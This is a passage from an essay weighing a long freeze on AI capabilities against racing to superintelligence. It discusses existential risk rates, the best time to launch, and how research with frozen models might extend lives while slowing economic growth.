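If Thorstad is right and the risk never falls, growth loses its advantage. Catastrophe is then certain eventually, and only its timing can change. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last about a thousand years. If further technology raised the risk to 1% and kept it there, humanity could expect to last about a hundred. Trammell and Aschenbrenner recognise that acceleration can shorten humanity's survival in this way. So people who doubt that the time of perils will end have more reason to want a standstill, even though they have less reason to hope it will save humanity in the long run.

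AI could itself end the dangerous period. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence with the right goals could help countries avoid war and develop defences against new biological weapons. Thorstad mentions a similar idea, that AI might put civilisation under the control of a single agent able to manage its risks, but sets it aside as too large for his paper. For anyone who finds this plausible, a long freeze has a real drawback that is missing from the growth model. But the benefit would come only after a successful launch, so it has to be weighed against the chance of a failed one.

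### Medicine and science with frozen models

Both arguments are weaker if existing AI can already speed up research. Bostrom compares a world with superintelligence to one where people mostly go on dying as they do now. In a capability freeze, scientists would keep working, with access to models that have already solved open problems in physics.

Bostrom doubts that AI just short of AGI would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then reach patients all over the world. That is a good objection over five years, but thirty years is long enough to test a drug, learn from its failure and test its successor. Bostrom himself considers a breakthrough against ageing more plausible if AGI is still decades away.

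Suppose research with frozen AI models doubled the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 80. In his model, the acceptable risk in the now-or-never case would fall only from 97% to 94%, but the best time to launch would change much more. If safety research removed 10% of the remaining risk each year, people would launch when the risk had fallen to 10% instead of 19%. The best wait would rise from eight months to 6.6 years for a starting risk of 20%, and from 9.4 years to 15.3 for a starting risk of 50%.

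In a more dramatic example from Bostrom, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. They might then prefer to wait fifty years for superintelligence. The risk of death would stay at today's level for five years and then fall to a tenth of that for the other forty-five, so about as many people would die during the whole wait as die in 9.5 years today.

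Smaller improvements would help too. If annual deaths fell by 1% a year throughout a thirty-year freeze, about 250 million fewer people would die in that time than at the present rate. This figure is only illustrative, and nobody knows how much existing models can contribute. A model can suggest a thousand drugs in an afternoon, but researchers still have to test which of them harm the liver. After some years, researchers might have solved most of the problems that a frozen model can help with by reasoning alone, and the remaining ones would need slow experiments. Cheaper computing and automated laboratories would help with some of these.

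A freeze could still slow the economy, and so the growth of the wealth that is supposed to pay for safety. If AI progress would have kept growth at 3% a year and a freeze lowered it to 2%, the economy would take 35 years to double instead of 23. On Trammell and Aschenbrenner's account, this would delay the shift to safety. Governments could make up for some of the delay by spending more on safety now, which is a choice in their model.

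Faster research also brings dangers. A frozen model that helps design a vaccine may also help somebody else design a pathogen, and people could develop new weapons even though AI had stopped improving. If the models of December 2026 are good enough to replace many researchers, technology could change very rapidly for decades despite the freeze, and the yearly risk could rise well above 0.1%.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* suggests that a few years of differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, could be quite valuable if transformative AI may come soon. A capability freeze would do this on a large scale by holding back more capable AI while vaccines and disease monitoring improved. But a freeze would do this automatically only for AI, and governments would still have to decide which biological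 research to fund and which to restrict.

Many of the deaths in Bostrom's argument also have causes that people know how to reduce without AI. Air pollution and cars together kill about eight million people a year, roughly 13% of all deaths. Cleaner power stations and safer roads would save many of these people long before a cure for ageing arrived.
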